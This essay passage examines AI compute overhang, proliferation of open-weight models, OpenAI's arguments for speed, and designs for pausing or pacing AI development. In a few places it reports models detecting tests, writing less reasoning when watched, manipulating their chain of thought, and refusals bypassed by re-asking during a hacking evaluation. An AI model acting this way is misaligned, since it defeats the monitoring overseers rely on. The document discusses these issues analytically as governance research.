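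Having more developers may also make each one less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down, and the winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The model also includes enmity, e. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind if a rival succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

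If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, they all settle on the same level of safety, from which none can gain by departing alone. The result is

probability of disaster = 1 − μ ÷ (e × n)

or zero if μ is at least e × n. With μ = 1 and e = 1, a race between two teams ends in disaster half the time, and a race between five teams 80% of the time. This is because a team that cuts corners improves its chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. The price it pays is that it might spoil a victory it would have had anyway, and with more rivals it has less chance of such a victory.

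Extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows its own capability but not the others', and if skill matters much more than cutting corners on safety. Only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. By the paper's formulas, with e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1% if μ is 5, but raises it from 56% to 72% if μ is 1. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that real teams were closer to knowing nothing, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. If every team knows everything about the others, extra teams always add risk.

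All the teams in this model draw their capability from the same range, so it fits rivals at the frontier much better than it fits a small group that cheaply trains a system like those the leaders had five years earlier. Such a group isn't in the race and gives the leaders no reason to hurry. Delay makes the race worse only if it lets newcomers catch up with the leaders.

### When the leaders can stay ahead and defend

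Pilz and colleagues mainly ask whether newcomers catch up with the leading developers. They distinguish two effects of cheaper chips and better algorithms. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more actors can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys more performance over time, so those with the largest budgets reach new levels. In their example, a large company is the first to train a model with capability X. Later a smaller company can afford to do the same, and finally an individual can, but by then the large company has a better model.

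New dangerous capabilities should therefore usually appear first among a few companies that governments can identify and oversee. These companies have time to discover the danger and warn others before it spreads. This makes the proliferation argument look much weaker, because people who acquire these capabilities later always face opponents with better systems.

The simple model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone gets the same improvements, and that people use only models they have trained themselves. In practice, the leading companies have widened their lead by spending more and publishing less about their improvements. AI companies' investment in compute rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design in 2019 but almost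 none of GPT-4's in 2023, so others had to rediscover its methods or wait for leaks. The third assumption also fails, but in a way that threatens the leaders' advantage, because people can download or steal models.

The lead also shrinks when better performance stops being useful. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a company that spends a fortune on the task today gains almost nothing over a student. A pause would have a similar result because it would cap the leaders' performance artificially. They could no longer benefit from the performance effect, while the access effect would continue for everyone still below the cap. Pilz and colleagues think a coordinated pause probably works only while few actors have the capability, and that a long one would need global coordination and strict oversight of compute. So although the distinction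 between the two effects weakens the case for fearing long timelines in general, it makes the fear of a long pause more reasonable.

Much then depends on where the leaders stop. If they stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system, everyone else can catch up without having one either. But training the next, more capable system gets cheaper for all of them. Suppose the first dangerous system needs ten times as much effective compute as the $1 billion system and would cost $10 billion today. At the illustrative rate of 4.2 times a year, it would cost about $135 million after three years and less than $8 million after five. The number of companies a government would have to watch would grow from a few to thousands during the pause.

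A lead helps the public only if someone can use it to protect them. This seems most feasible in computer security. A leading company can use its best model to find software flaws, which the software's owners can repair before weaker models find them. An installed repair works as well against fifty attackers as against five. Leading companies can also run many more copies of a model than a small group can, which may help even where their models are only slightly better.

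Biology looks worse because, as Pilz and colleagues note, even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker one. Defence may have to rely on controlling materials, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Compute may not be much of an obstacle to building such tools. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. If some dangerous biological tools need this little compute to train, many people can already afford it, and delay adds little to that part of the danger.

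Defenders also need permission to act. An automated system that protects a hospital may need access to the hospital's network and the authority to make decisions without asking anyone, and one that protects people from manipulation may have to read private messages. Defenders' lead over a hostile state is also much smaller than their lead over an individual, because a state could train models fairly close to the frontier.

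Misalignment is the hardest case because if nobody can control AI beyond a certain level, the leaders can't safely use such systems for defence. A responsible company might refuse to deploy its model, but as training gets cheaper, someone less careful will eventually be able to build a similar one. Responsible companies' lead might even shrink because they put safety first. This is a problem for supporters of a pause, many of whom want one because they expect misalignment. Those who want to hurry face a problem too, because building such a system first doesn't help a company that can't control it.

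The earlier formula shows how much defence could matter. Suppose that 45 newcomers join five developers who each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the newcomers are more reckless and each has a 3% chance, the total risk is 76%. If good defences hold each newcomer's chance to 0.1%, the total risk is about 9%.

### How long the lead lasts

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is the best current measure of how much time defenders have. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models released between January and May 2026 were on average four months behind the best closed ones. The difference was 8 points on Epoch's index, similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch analysis had put the lag at three months.

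In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. The institute also tested models on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model from November 2025. The network had no active defenders, so the test doesn't show what either model could do to a well-protected company.

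Safeguards were barely a hindrance. DeepSeek V4-Pro, one of the open-weight models, sometimes refused a task, but the testers just asked again. Cost was no obstacle either. An attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models AISI used for comparison, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

Other evidence suggests that the lag is longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a newer estimate, from October 2026, of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American evaluation of Moonshot's next open-weight model. It beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models at offensive tasks, and it couldn't reach the hardest levels of a test that uses real flaws in Google's Chrome browser. A LessWrong post, *How far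 behind are open models*, compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, the four-month lag that Epoch estimated might be closer to eight months. The post also cautions that outside companies sometimes run open models badly, which makes the models look worse than they are. AISI didn't claim that open-weight models would soon match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

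The scarcity of money, researchers and chips limits who can be first much more than who can be second. The high cost of frontier training is the main reason to expect the lead to last, since few companies can pay for the largest runs. Barnett adds that relatively few researchers can push the frontier forward and that most AI chips, weighted by performance, are in a small number of large data centres. Yet on Epoch AI's estimates, which are speculative for closed models, xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and less than five months later DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, came within one point of it on the index with under a hundredth of the compute. If xAI did rely on sheer compute, Grok 4 is an extreme case, and most leaders will be harder to catch.

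Only a few companies publish these open-weight models, and they have skilled staff and large clusters of their own. A capability spreads from them to everyone when they publish the weights. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, so the number of people with access can jump in a day, without waiting years for chips to get cheaper and algorithms to improve.

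The claim that short timelines protect against proliferation is weaker if open-weight models stay four to eight months behind the best models. An AGI built in 2028 would then have an open-weight equal by the middle of 2029, and one built in 2040 would have an equal by the middle of 2041. The public would have the same few months to prepare after either AGI was built, but the earlier date would leave much less time beforehand to secure software and control dangerous materials. Delay matters more if governments can stop companies from publishing or losing the weights of dangerous models. Anyone who wanted such a model would then have to train it, and more people could afford to as the price of training fell.

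A short lag is also a problem for OpenAI's preferred combination of short timelines and a slow takeoff. If takeoff lasts three years and followers are six months behind, many other groups will have roughly human-level AI for most of that time. A faster takeoff would let the leader get much further ahead before anyone caught up, but it would remove the time to learn from experience that was supposed to make an early start safe.

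## The case that overhang arguments excuse speed

Critics make two separate objections to OpenAI's claim that shorter timelines mean less compute overhang. One is that the company never believed the claim, or at least never acted on it. The other is that the claim is false. Chip deals and public statements are evidence about what OpenAI's leaders believed, but not about whether a long timeline would make takeoff faster.

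### Altman's plans for more chips

The accusation of insincerity rests mainly on Altman's later efforts to expand the supply of chips. In February 2024, a year after OpenAI's statement, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was in talks with the United Arab Emirates and other investors to raise up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out the conflict in Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* (2024). If takeoff is slower when developers have little spare compute, a huge increase in compute should make it faster. Lovely didn't expect Altman to raise the full sum, but he reckoned that one percent of it would nearly double the industry's spending on chip-making equipment from the previous year.

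Altman's later plans were still very large. In September 2025, he wrote in *Abundant Intelligence* that OpenAI wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. Around the same time, OpenAI and Nvidia announced a partnership that Salian's *NVIDIA, OpenAI Announce ‘the Biggest AI Infrastructure Deployment in History’* said would involve multi-gigawatt data centres with millions of GPUs. The Information's *Sam Altman Wants 250 Gigawatts of Power. Is That Possible?* reported that he had also floated 250 gigawatts by 2033 inside the company, about a third of peak power consumption in the United States. OpenAI's actual commitments are smaller. Nvidia's chief executive said in August 2026 that OpenAI had committed to 12 gigawatts by 2030, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets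 in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) puts its computing commitments at around $750 billion by the end of the decade.

In *Abundant Intelligence*, Altman argued for more compute on the grounds of demand and money, and didn't mention overhang. He wrote that with too little compute, people might have to choose between curing cancer and giving every student a tutor, and that more compute is "the literal key to increasing revenue". The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* concludes that overhang was an "excuse" for rushing ahead, and that the push for hardware showed the excuse was hollow.

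The chip market makes the conflict harder to explain away. According to Steve Newman on Second Thoughts, manufacturers were making close to 100 million GPUs a year before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, mostly for video games, and developers could easily use such chips for language models instead. So there was some unused hardware to absorb. But by May 2023 GPUs were so scarce that Elon Musk, quoted by Lovely, called them harder to get than drugs. Once developers were using every chip they could buy, the overhang argument gave them no reason to order more, because scarce compute would keep takeoff slow.

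Some people at OpenAI may have sincerely believed the overhang argument in 2023 while others planned the chip factories. The statement described what many people there thought, and Lovely notes that Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two board members who later voted to fire Altman, had reviewed drafts of it. Altman may also have changed his mind, and Lovely invited him to explain if he had. The safest conclusion is that worry about overhang had little influence on OpenAI's decisions about hardware.

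### Promises to be careful later

Scott Alexander was suspicious of OpenAI's statement before the chip plans became known. On Astral Codex Ten, he compared it to an imagined ExxonMobil statement, excellent in tone, that promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change "starts to be a real threat". An environmentalist might be touched at first, then wonder why the company thinks the threat is still in the future and whether it will keep pumping oil until then. Alexander felt the same way about OpenAI's statement because the company promised caution at some indefinite time without expressing regret about what it was doing or changing any of it.

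He conceded that the comparison is partly unfair, because every half degree of warming does some harm, whereas AI may do little harm until it reaches a dangerous level. A company could therefore reasonably build harmless chatbots first and become careful later. But he argued that even harmless chatbots shorten the time left for alignment research. The forecasting site Metaculus had moved its estimate for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which would leave researchers eight years instead of twenty, though he suspected that the forecasters had overreacted. A closer comparison would be an oil company that invents a fuel that puts the major cities under water by 2031, when environmentalists had planned to have solar power ready in 2045.

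The overhang argument is a direct response to this complaint, since it implies that the early years OpenAI uses up will partly come back as a longer takeoff. But as Alexander observed, the extra time is useful only if the companies that hurried then behave well and don't use their lead to release lucrative products. Anyone can check an argument about chips for themselves, but they have to judge how likely a speaker is to keep a promise about future conduct, and the speaker's record and interests are relevant evidence.

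OpenAI has since kept the promise in part. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) recounts that when OpenAI found that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking, it paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests. The pause was expensive, and it is the sort of caution the 2023 argument relied on. But about half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

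### Whether chips in use count as an overhang

Altman's defenders can fairly reply that chips don't create an overhang if they are put to use at once. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions*, who works on AI hardware, compared two worlds. In one, investors ignore AI for twenty years while the cost of compute halves every two to three years. Compute becomes 256 times cheaper, so $7 trillion worth of it costs $27 billion, and someone finally trains a huge network with no experience of slightly smaller ones. In the other, every new chip goes straight into an AI cluster, so developers see how each model behaves before they have the hardware for a much larger one. The commenter likened the first world to an explosion and the second to strong but steady acceleration.

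This means Altman didn't flatly contradict himself. A developer that buys chips and immediately trains larger models on them has little unused compute, while a developer under a pause may accumulate a lot.

But chips can be busy without working on the largest model, so they can still contribute to an overhang if the term is defined by what developers could quickly do. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example of a company that devotes 64% of its compute to research on new capabilities and 19% to serving customers. They want such companies to move compute away from research, and in their example the research share falls to 19%. If the company later reversed this shift, it could multiply its research compute by about 3.4 without buying any chips. Any developer with many customers has a similar reserve if it is willing to serve them less.

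Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in the LessWrong comments that the defenders were making the wrong comparison. He thought they should compare Altman's plan with a world in which OpenAI does just as well but Altman doesn't try to build all those extra chips, rather than with a world that neglects AI for twenty years. If someone then discovered a much better algorithm, there would be less hardware to run it on. The hardware specialist had argued that chips designed for today's networks might not be able to run a very different system. Byrnes answered that someone who wants fewer red cars in the world shouldn't build 100 huge car factories just because blue cars are in demand.

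Byrnes's point needs qualifying, because extra chips don't increase the proportional jump in effective compute that a more efficient algorithm brings. If a new algorithm is ten times as efficient as the old one, a developer's effective compute rises tenfold whether it has a thousand chips or a million. Extra chips do let the developer run more copies of the new system.

The proposed factory is a bigger problem for OpenAI's argument than the chips themselves. The reason to expect a slow takeoff from an early AGI is that its developers would have to wait for more hardware. A factory that produced a gigawatt a week could, in 12 weeks, supply all 12 gigawatts that OpenAI has reportedly committed to build by 2030. Altman expected the factory to take years, so AGI might arrive before it does. But if the factory comes first, hardware will limit the speed of takeoff much less.

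A defender can answer that huge investment before AGI is what a slow takeoff looks like. One commenter cited Paul Christiano, who expected annual spending on hardware and AI research to reach something like trillions of dollars. Another argued that investors would pay for the factories anyway once AGI became profitable, so Altman would only be starting early. These replies show that a chip boom is compatible with a slow takeoff, but not that a larger boom would slow takeoff down.

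The defence also assumes enough customers to keep the chips in use. In July 2026 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, wrote in *Building abundant intelligence* that the company aimed to deploy capacity "against credible demand". But Sam Altman warned at an event on 16 November that many suppliers were planning around the same few buyers, according to Duprey's *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors Betting on Endless AI* (2026). *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) cites a Gartner estimate that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. If the customers don't come, some of the hardware could end up idle and cheap, which would be an overhang in the strictest sense. That hadn't happened by November, when Fakti.bg reported that supply still lagged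 behind demand.

### Earlier does not always mean slower

None of this settles whether the original argument was right, since a company can defend a true claim because it is profitable. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* accepts this. It recommends giving an argument no extra weight when an AI executive makes it, and says most such arguments fail on their merits.

Byrnes used two thought experiments to separate the date of AGI from the speed of takeoff. If all the technical, economic and intellectual progress of the next century happened overnight, AGI would arrive tomorrow and takeoff would last about a day. If everyone on Earth hibernated for twenty years and then carried on where they had left off, AGI would arrive twenty years later and takeoff would be no faster. So the date of AGI doesn't by itself determine the speed of takeoff. Anyone who claims that a particular way of speeding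 up AI slows takeoff has to identify the bottleneck that will hold takeoff back and show that the speedup leaves it in place. Byrnes thought that most people who expect AGI to come from present methods, including Altman in 2023, saw the number of chips as the bottleneck.

The commenter Byrnes was arguing with had claimed that pushing every technology forward at once would be safer. The commenter conceded that he had perhaps got "carried away" with this idea, but he still held that capping training runs at 10²⁶ operations for a decade or longer would make it very easy for a rogue actor to suddenly build a far more powerful AI than anyone else had. Byrnes's examples don't refute this narrower claim, because chips and methods can keep improving during a cap, but not during hibernation.

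### Thresholds and cheaper methods

MIRI's supplement also objects that intelligence probably has thresholds. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual at every step but quick by the standards of evolution, and the change from pre-industrial to industrial civilisation was quicker still. Other animals couldn't meaningfully adapt. If AI crosses a similar threshold, small, regular increases in compute could still cause change too fast for people to handle.

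The analogy is a good reason to doubt that a continuous takeoff must be manageable, but it is weaker evidence that AI development contains such a threshold. The human case is a single example, and chimpanzees couldn't study early humans or limit their numbers, whereas people can test a model and refuse to train the next one. The disagreement therefore depends on whether dangerous abilities emerge over several generations of models, which would give people a chance to react, or mostly within one.

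The supplement also warns that an AI could find ways to do the same work with less compute, and developers have already seen a small-scale example of this. Friar wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped optimise the software that serves OpenAI's models, which cut the cost of serving them by 20%. The same budget then pays for 1.25 times as much work. Getting a thousand times as much, roughly the scale MIRI has in mind, would take 31 successive improvements of that size. Nobody knows how many are possible, though the fact that humans need so little power suggests there is plenty of room.

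In a more striking example from Friar, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while the model produced a sixth as many tokens. Engineers changed how the surrounding software retained the model's reasoning and managed the information it was working with, but left the model itself unchanged. This is a single benchmark result reported by OpenAI itself, and people may have done most of the work. But it shows that a shortage of chips doesn't prevent sudden gains from better methods.

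### How many copies a training run leaves behind

Even a developer that has used every available chip to train its model will have an inference overhang when training ends. The size of this overhang follows from two standard approximations. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6ND operations. For each token, about 2N operations go into running the model and another 4N into working out how to adjust its parameters. Generating a token after training needs only the first part, 2N operations. So the compute that trained the model can generate

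6ND ÷ 2N = 3D tokens

The operations used to train a model on 15 trillion tokens are enough to generate 45 trillion, whatever the model's size, because the number of parameters cancels out.

Suppose that training took 90 days, and that the developer then spends another 90 days running copies on the same hardware at 10 tokens a second each. One copy would produce

10 × 86,400 × 90 ≈ 77.8 million tokens

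and 45 trillion divided by 77.8 million is about 580,000. The developer could therefore run some 580,000 copies at once. Ten tokens a second is roughly 450 words a minute, about three times as fast as people talk. Because the copies don't sleep, they would together put in as many hours as 2.4 million people working 40 hours a week.

The calculation assumes that chips run as efficiently when generating text as when training a model. They often don't, because when generating text they spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory. At a quarter of the efficiency, there would be about 145,000 copies. A developer might also prefer fewer, faster copies, such as 58,000 at 100 tokens a second. But many developers now follow initial training with a long phase in which the model practises tasks and learns from the results. If that phase doubles total training compute without making the model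 larger, the same 90 days of hardware time can run twice as many copies.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argued that delay is dangerous because training a neural network takes more compute than running it, but that is true without any delay. An early AGI's training cluster might even be able to run more copies of it, since less efficient methods would require a larger training run. A later AGI might need a smaller cluster, but its developer could probably buy or rent many more chips elsewhere. So developing AGI sooner doesn't clearly reduce the number of copies, and rushing to build chips increases it.

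### OpenAI's reasons in September 2026

By September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist was defending speed on other grounds in *An Alien Mind*, which doesn't mention overhang (Pachocki, 2026). He thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people need AI to defend them against other AI. He expects AI agents to be able to break into all but the most secure computer systems, and he expects some to pursue their own objectives by bargaining with, tricking or blackmailing people. Powerful, aligned systems could secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection.

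This argument is open to different objections. OpenAI's 2023 reasoning would favour an early start even if there were only one AI developer in the world. The need for defence depends on what everyone else is doing, so an agreement that slowed all the leading developers would weaken the defensive argument. That argument would still apply to some extent to anyone outside the agreement.

Pachocki writes that there is a narrow window in which to use the best available models to make critical systems more secure. That isn't always a reason to train new models, because defenders can use the ones they already have. They need smarter models only if attackers are about to get smarter ones too.

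Defenders also have to be able to trust the AI they use. OpenAI mainly checks its models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work on a problem. Pachocki reports that this is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models can manipulate their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. He also offers some support for the old claim that safety research needs advanced models, since chain-of-thought monitoring only became possible with progress on reasoning models. But if each new generation is harder to check than the last, the extra months with advanced AI that were supposed to justify an early start will be less useful.

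Pachocki himself warns that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness". He believes no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards. Yet he writes that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself, because he thinks this is the only way to stay at the frontier. In *An Alien Mind*, a commentary on Pachocki's essay, Mowshowitz (2026) highlights the point that researchers can steer progress and have so far mostly steered it towards self-improvement.

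About a week after Pachocki's essay, Altman also endorsed "pacing" AI development. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), he said that a greater focus on safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly.

Commentators then became suspicious of the motives behind calls to slow down. *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) allowed that such calls may be sincere but argued that a slower pace would also serve the leading companies' strategic interests. *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race* (Hsiao, 2026) pointed out that a coordinated slowdown could ease the pressure on those companies' finances, though public evidence doesn't establish that this was the motive. If self-interest were enough to discredit an argument, it would discredit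 both OpenAI's 2023 case for haste and its 2026 case for slowing down.

OpenAI's commercial pressures have grown since then. According to Hindustan Times, its annualised revenue at the end of November was $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook. The company was preparing for a possible stock market listing and the launch of cybersecurity models. Such models could both provide the defence that Pachocki wants and bring in money, so their release alone won't show which reason mattered more.

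## The case for delay designed to avoid both dangers

Some people accept that unused compute can pile up during a delay and that latecomers can catch up, but still want a delay. The amount of compute that piles up depends on what the delay forbids, when it begins and how it ends, so they would rather change those terms than give up on delay.

### What each kind of pause lets build up

In *Pause For Thought* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Scott Alexander sorted the options after a debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about what a pause meant.

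A *simple pause* is a halt of fixed length, such as the six months that thousands of scientists and business people requested in a 2023 open letter. Many participants had signed the letter, but the organisers couldn't find anyone to defend its request. Companies probably needed more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway. Meanwhile, an overhang would build up, and any company or country that ignored the pause would gain on those that complied. But the jump at the end would be modest. If each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute roughly doubles in six months on the same budget.

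A *surgical pause* starts just before AI becomes dangerous and ends before rivals catch up. Little hardware builds up, because the pause is short and the leading developers use as much as they can afford until it starts.

A *regulatory pause* lasts until a government has an agency that can examine frontier models. David Manheim, who argued for one in the debate, wanted the agency to approve small models and new uses of old ones easily, and to watch new frontier models closely. Regulators might test a model by asking it to hack computers or spread copies of itself. Chips and methods accumulate while the government sets up the agency, but afterwards developers can use them only in models the agency approves one at a time. Alexander expected such an agency to be overcautious, like drug regulators, who keep most medicines safe but approve few new ones. An agency that exempts small models does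 nothing to stop those models from proliferating.

A *total stop* has no planned end, so it could build up the most overhang. Holly Elmore, who organises protests against AI companies, told Alexander that campaigners mostly want something close to this. They want a long pause that might give researchers time to solve alignment, or would at least keep people alive if alignment is impossible. Matthew Barnett (not the MIRI researcher with the same surname) warned that an indefinite pause would either collapse, with developers suddenly using the whole overhang, or need increasingly harsh international pressure to sustain it.

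### Saving the slowdown for the end

People in this debate call the last stretch before dangerous AI "crunch time". OpenAI's supporters argued in 2023 for reaching it early because time is most valuable then. Those who favour a late slowdown accept the same premise but conclude that developers should prolong crunch time once it begins.

Bostrom reached a similar design in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers only the interests of people who already exist. As in 2014, this gives him a reason to favour speed, and he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. For many settings of his model, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. His result depends heavily on the restriction to existing people, because counting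 future generations as well makes a catastrophe much worse and a delay less harmful by comparison.

The length of a late slowdown depends on how far the leader is ahead of its competitors. In Alexander's example, the West is about to build dangerous AI and China is two years behind, so the West should pause for just under two years. A leading company could do this alone by using up its lead, though it could gain more time if others joined.

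ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six or seven months behind the United States, but estimates that it would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow closely. Chinese companies train on the output of American models and copy methods that American companies have already proved. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would probably slow down somewhat too. ChinaTalk therefore expects limits on compute or on automated research to reduce the American lead but not eliminate it. Holding finished models back from release might not shrink the lead at all, because Chinese companies would have to wait for them as well.

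Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is also optimistic, because the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI takes over more of the research, compute can increasingly replace researchers, so a country with nine times the compute could tolerate losing a few months. This argument depends on keeping chips out of China, and on China not pooling its compute in one project while American companies divide theirs.

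Zach Stein-Perlman, who contributed to the debate that Alexander described, worried less about Chinese companies being careless than about there being too many leading companies. He thought a small group on friendly terms could more easily avoid racing near the end. By this reasoning, a slowdown that lets three more developers reach the frontier does harm even if all three are responsible.

A late slowdown also has to restrain research done by AI. In 2023, a six-month halt to training would have given human researchers six months to improve their methods. If AI systems do most of the research, they might make several years' worth of improvements in that time, and a rule that stopped only large training runs would then quickly create a large overhang.

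A common objection to waiting is that nobody may recognise the right moment. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, changed his public position within a few months. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from earlier in 2026, he wanted governments to require testing of powerful models and to be able to block dangerous ones. He thought harsher measures might become necessary "perhaps relatively soon" but advised against getting ahead of events. By September he was calling for a slowdown, partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. If he was right both times, a slowdown went from premature to necessary in much less time than most legislatures need to pass a law.

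Supporters of a surgical pause reply that it is better to err by stopping early and by assuming a small lead. Another reply is to choose the trigger in advance. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the US government to specify now when automated AI research would pose severe risks. If AI crosses that threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to wider use of existing models. They aren't certain that the benefits of such a slowdown outweigh its drawbacks, so they favour preparations that would be worth having even if automated research never became dangerous. Choosing a threshold in advance reduces the temptation to keep going, but someone still has to measure whether AI has crossed it. The outside testers of OpenAI's Astra couldn't tell whether it was safe, and a late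 slowdown would rely on the same kind of test with more at stake.

### A ceiling that rises

Governments could also cap training runs and raise the cap on a schedule, so that developers never get the whole reserve at once. Suppose that the largest run developers could afford doubles every year, and that a cap holds the largest permitted run fixed for three years. Developers could then train with eight times as much compute as the law allows. If the government abolishes the cap, they can take all of the eightfold gain in one step. If it raises the cap by a factor c every year, while the largest affordable run keeps growing by a factor h, the time until the cap no longer binds is

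log(unused multiple) ÷ log(c ÷ h) years

With c = 4 and h = 2 this takes three years, and with c = 3 it takes just over five. In both cases the largest runs grow faster than the twofold a year they would have grown without a cap. This is why Belrose complains that lifting a pause in stages only partly helps. A government can make the growth after a freeze as gradual as it likes by lifting the cap more slowly, but it can't avoid the extra growth unless it keeps some cap permanently.

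A pause could let the cap on training runs rise slowly from the start instead of freezing it. If the cap grows by half every year while the largest affordable run doubles, then after three years the cap is more than three times its original size, and companies could afford runs about 2.4 times the cap, compared with 8 times under a freeze. Researchers would keep getting somewhat stronger models to study. The gap still widens every year, however, so this works best if the cap lasts until AGI. Someone might plan for a pause to last through the arrival of AGI, with the last progress coming from better algorithms or limited permitted scaling, so that no company ever uses the overhang. Stein-Perlman pointed out in an email to Alexander that the United States might then notice China catching up and end the pause early, which would let companies use the overhang.

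A group at the AI Futures Project, which studies how AI development might go, has proposed relatives of this design that act on AI research instead of on the size of training runs. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options:

- A temporary halt to improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on running models.
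- Minimum shares of compute for other purposes, for example 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the company has to publish. The government would adjust the shares as it measured capabilities.
- A cap, which might rise over time, on the capability of the models that companies use to automate AI research. The group's best guess is to allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
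- A limit on risk itself, enforced by independent assessors, such as less than 1% existential risk per month.

A rule that assigns 95% of a company's compute to other uses leaves at most 5% for research, so research compute could rise up to twentyfold if the rule suddenly lapsed. A nine-month waiting period holds back nine months of model progress, and that reserve doesn't grow with the number of years the rule lasts unless progress itself speeds up. The waiting period is therefore easier to end safely than a freeze, but it does less to slow anyone down and doesn't stop the price of existing capabilities from falling.

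The limit on risk would let developers move ahead when they had good evidence of safety, which is closest to what everyone wants. But it would require risk estimates that nobody knows how to produce. A risk of 1% a month is also high, since it adds up to about 11% over a year.

Companies can try to evade any of these limits. Belrose predicted, in a list that Alexander reprinted, that some would exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model, and that illegal laboratories in countries with a pause would secretly rent hardware in countries without one. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, accepts that evasion threatens almost every limit on the inputs to research, including waiting periods that don't mention compute, because a company can always break the rule on chips that nobody is watching. He proposes starting with disclosure: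 companies would regularly report how much compute goes to research, safety and customers, and independent auditors would check the reports. That might work well for a few large American companies with known data centres. It is much weaker against a secret cluster abroad, and a government that relied on it would need a separate way to find chips whose owners report nothing.

### Restricting chips and research as well as training

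If cheaper chips and better methods cause both dangers, the most direct remedy is to slow progress on them too. MIRI's Technical Governance Team drafted a treaty on this principle in 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 21 times the compute the ban would allow, and that Kimi K2.5, which falls below the EU's threshold, took nearly six times the ban's limit.

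The draft would also require anyone with more computing power than about 16 Nvidia H100 chips to keep it in facilities that inspectors can monitor. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, so any accumulated hardware would at least be in known places. Finally, governments would prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

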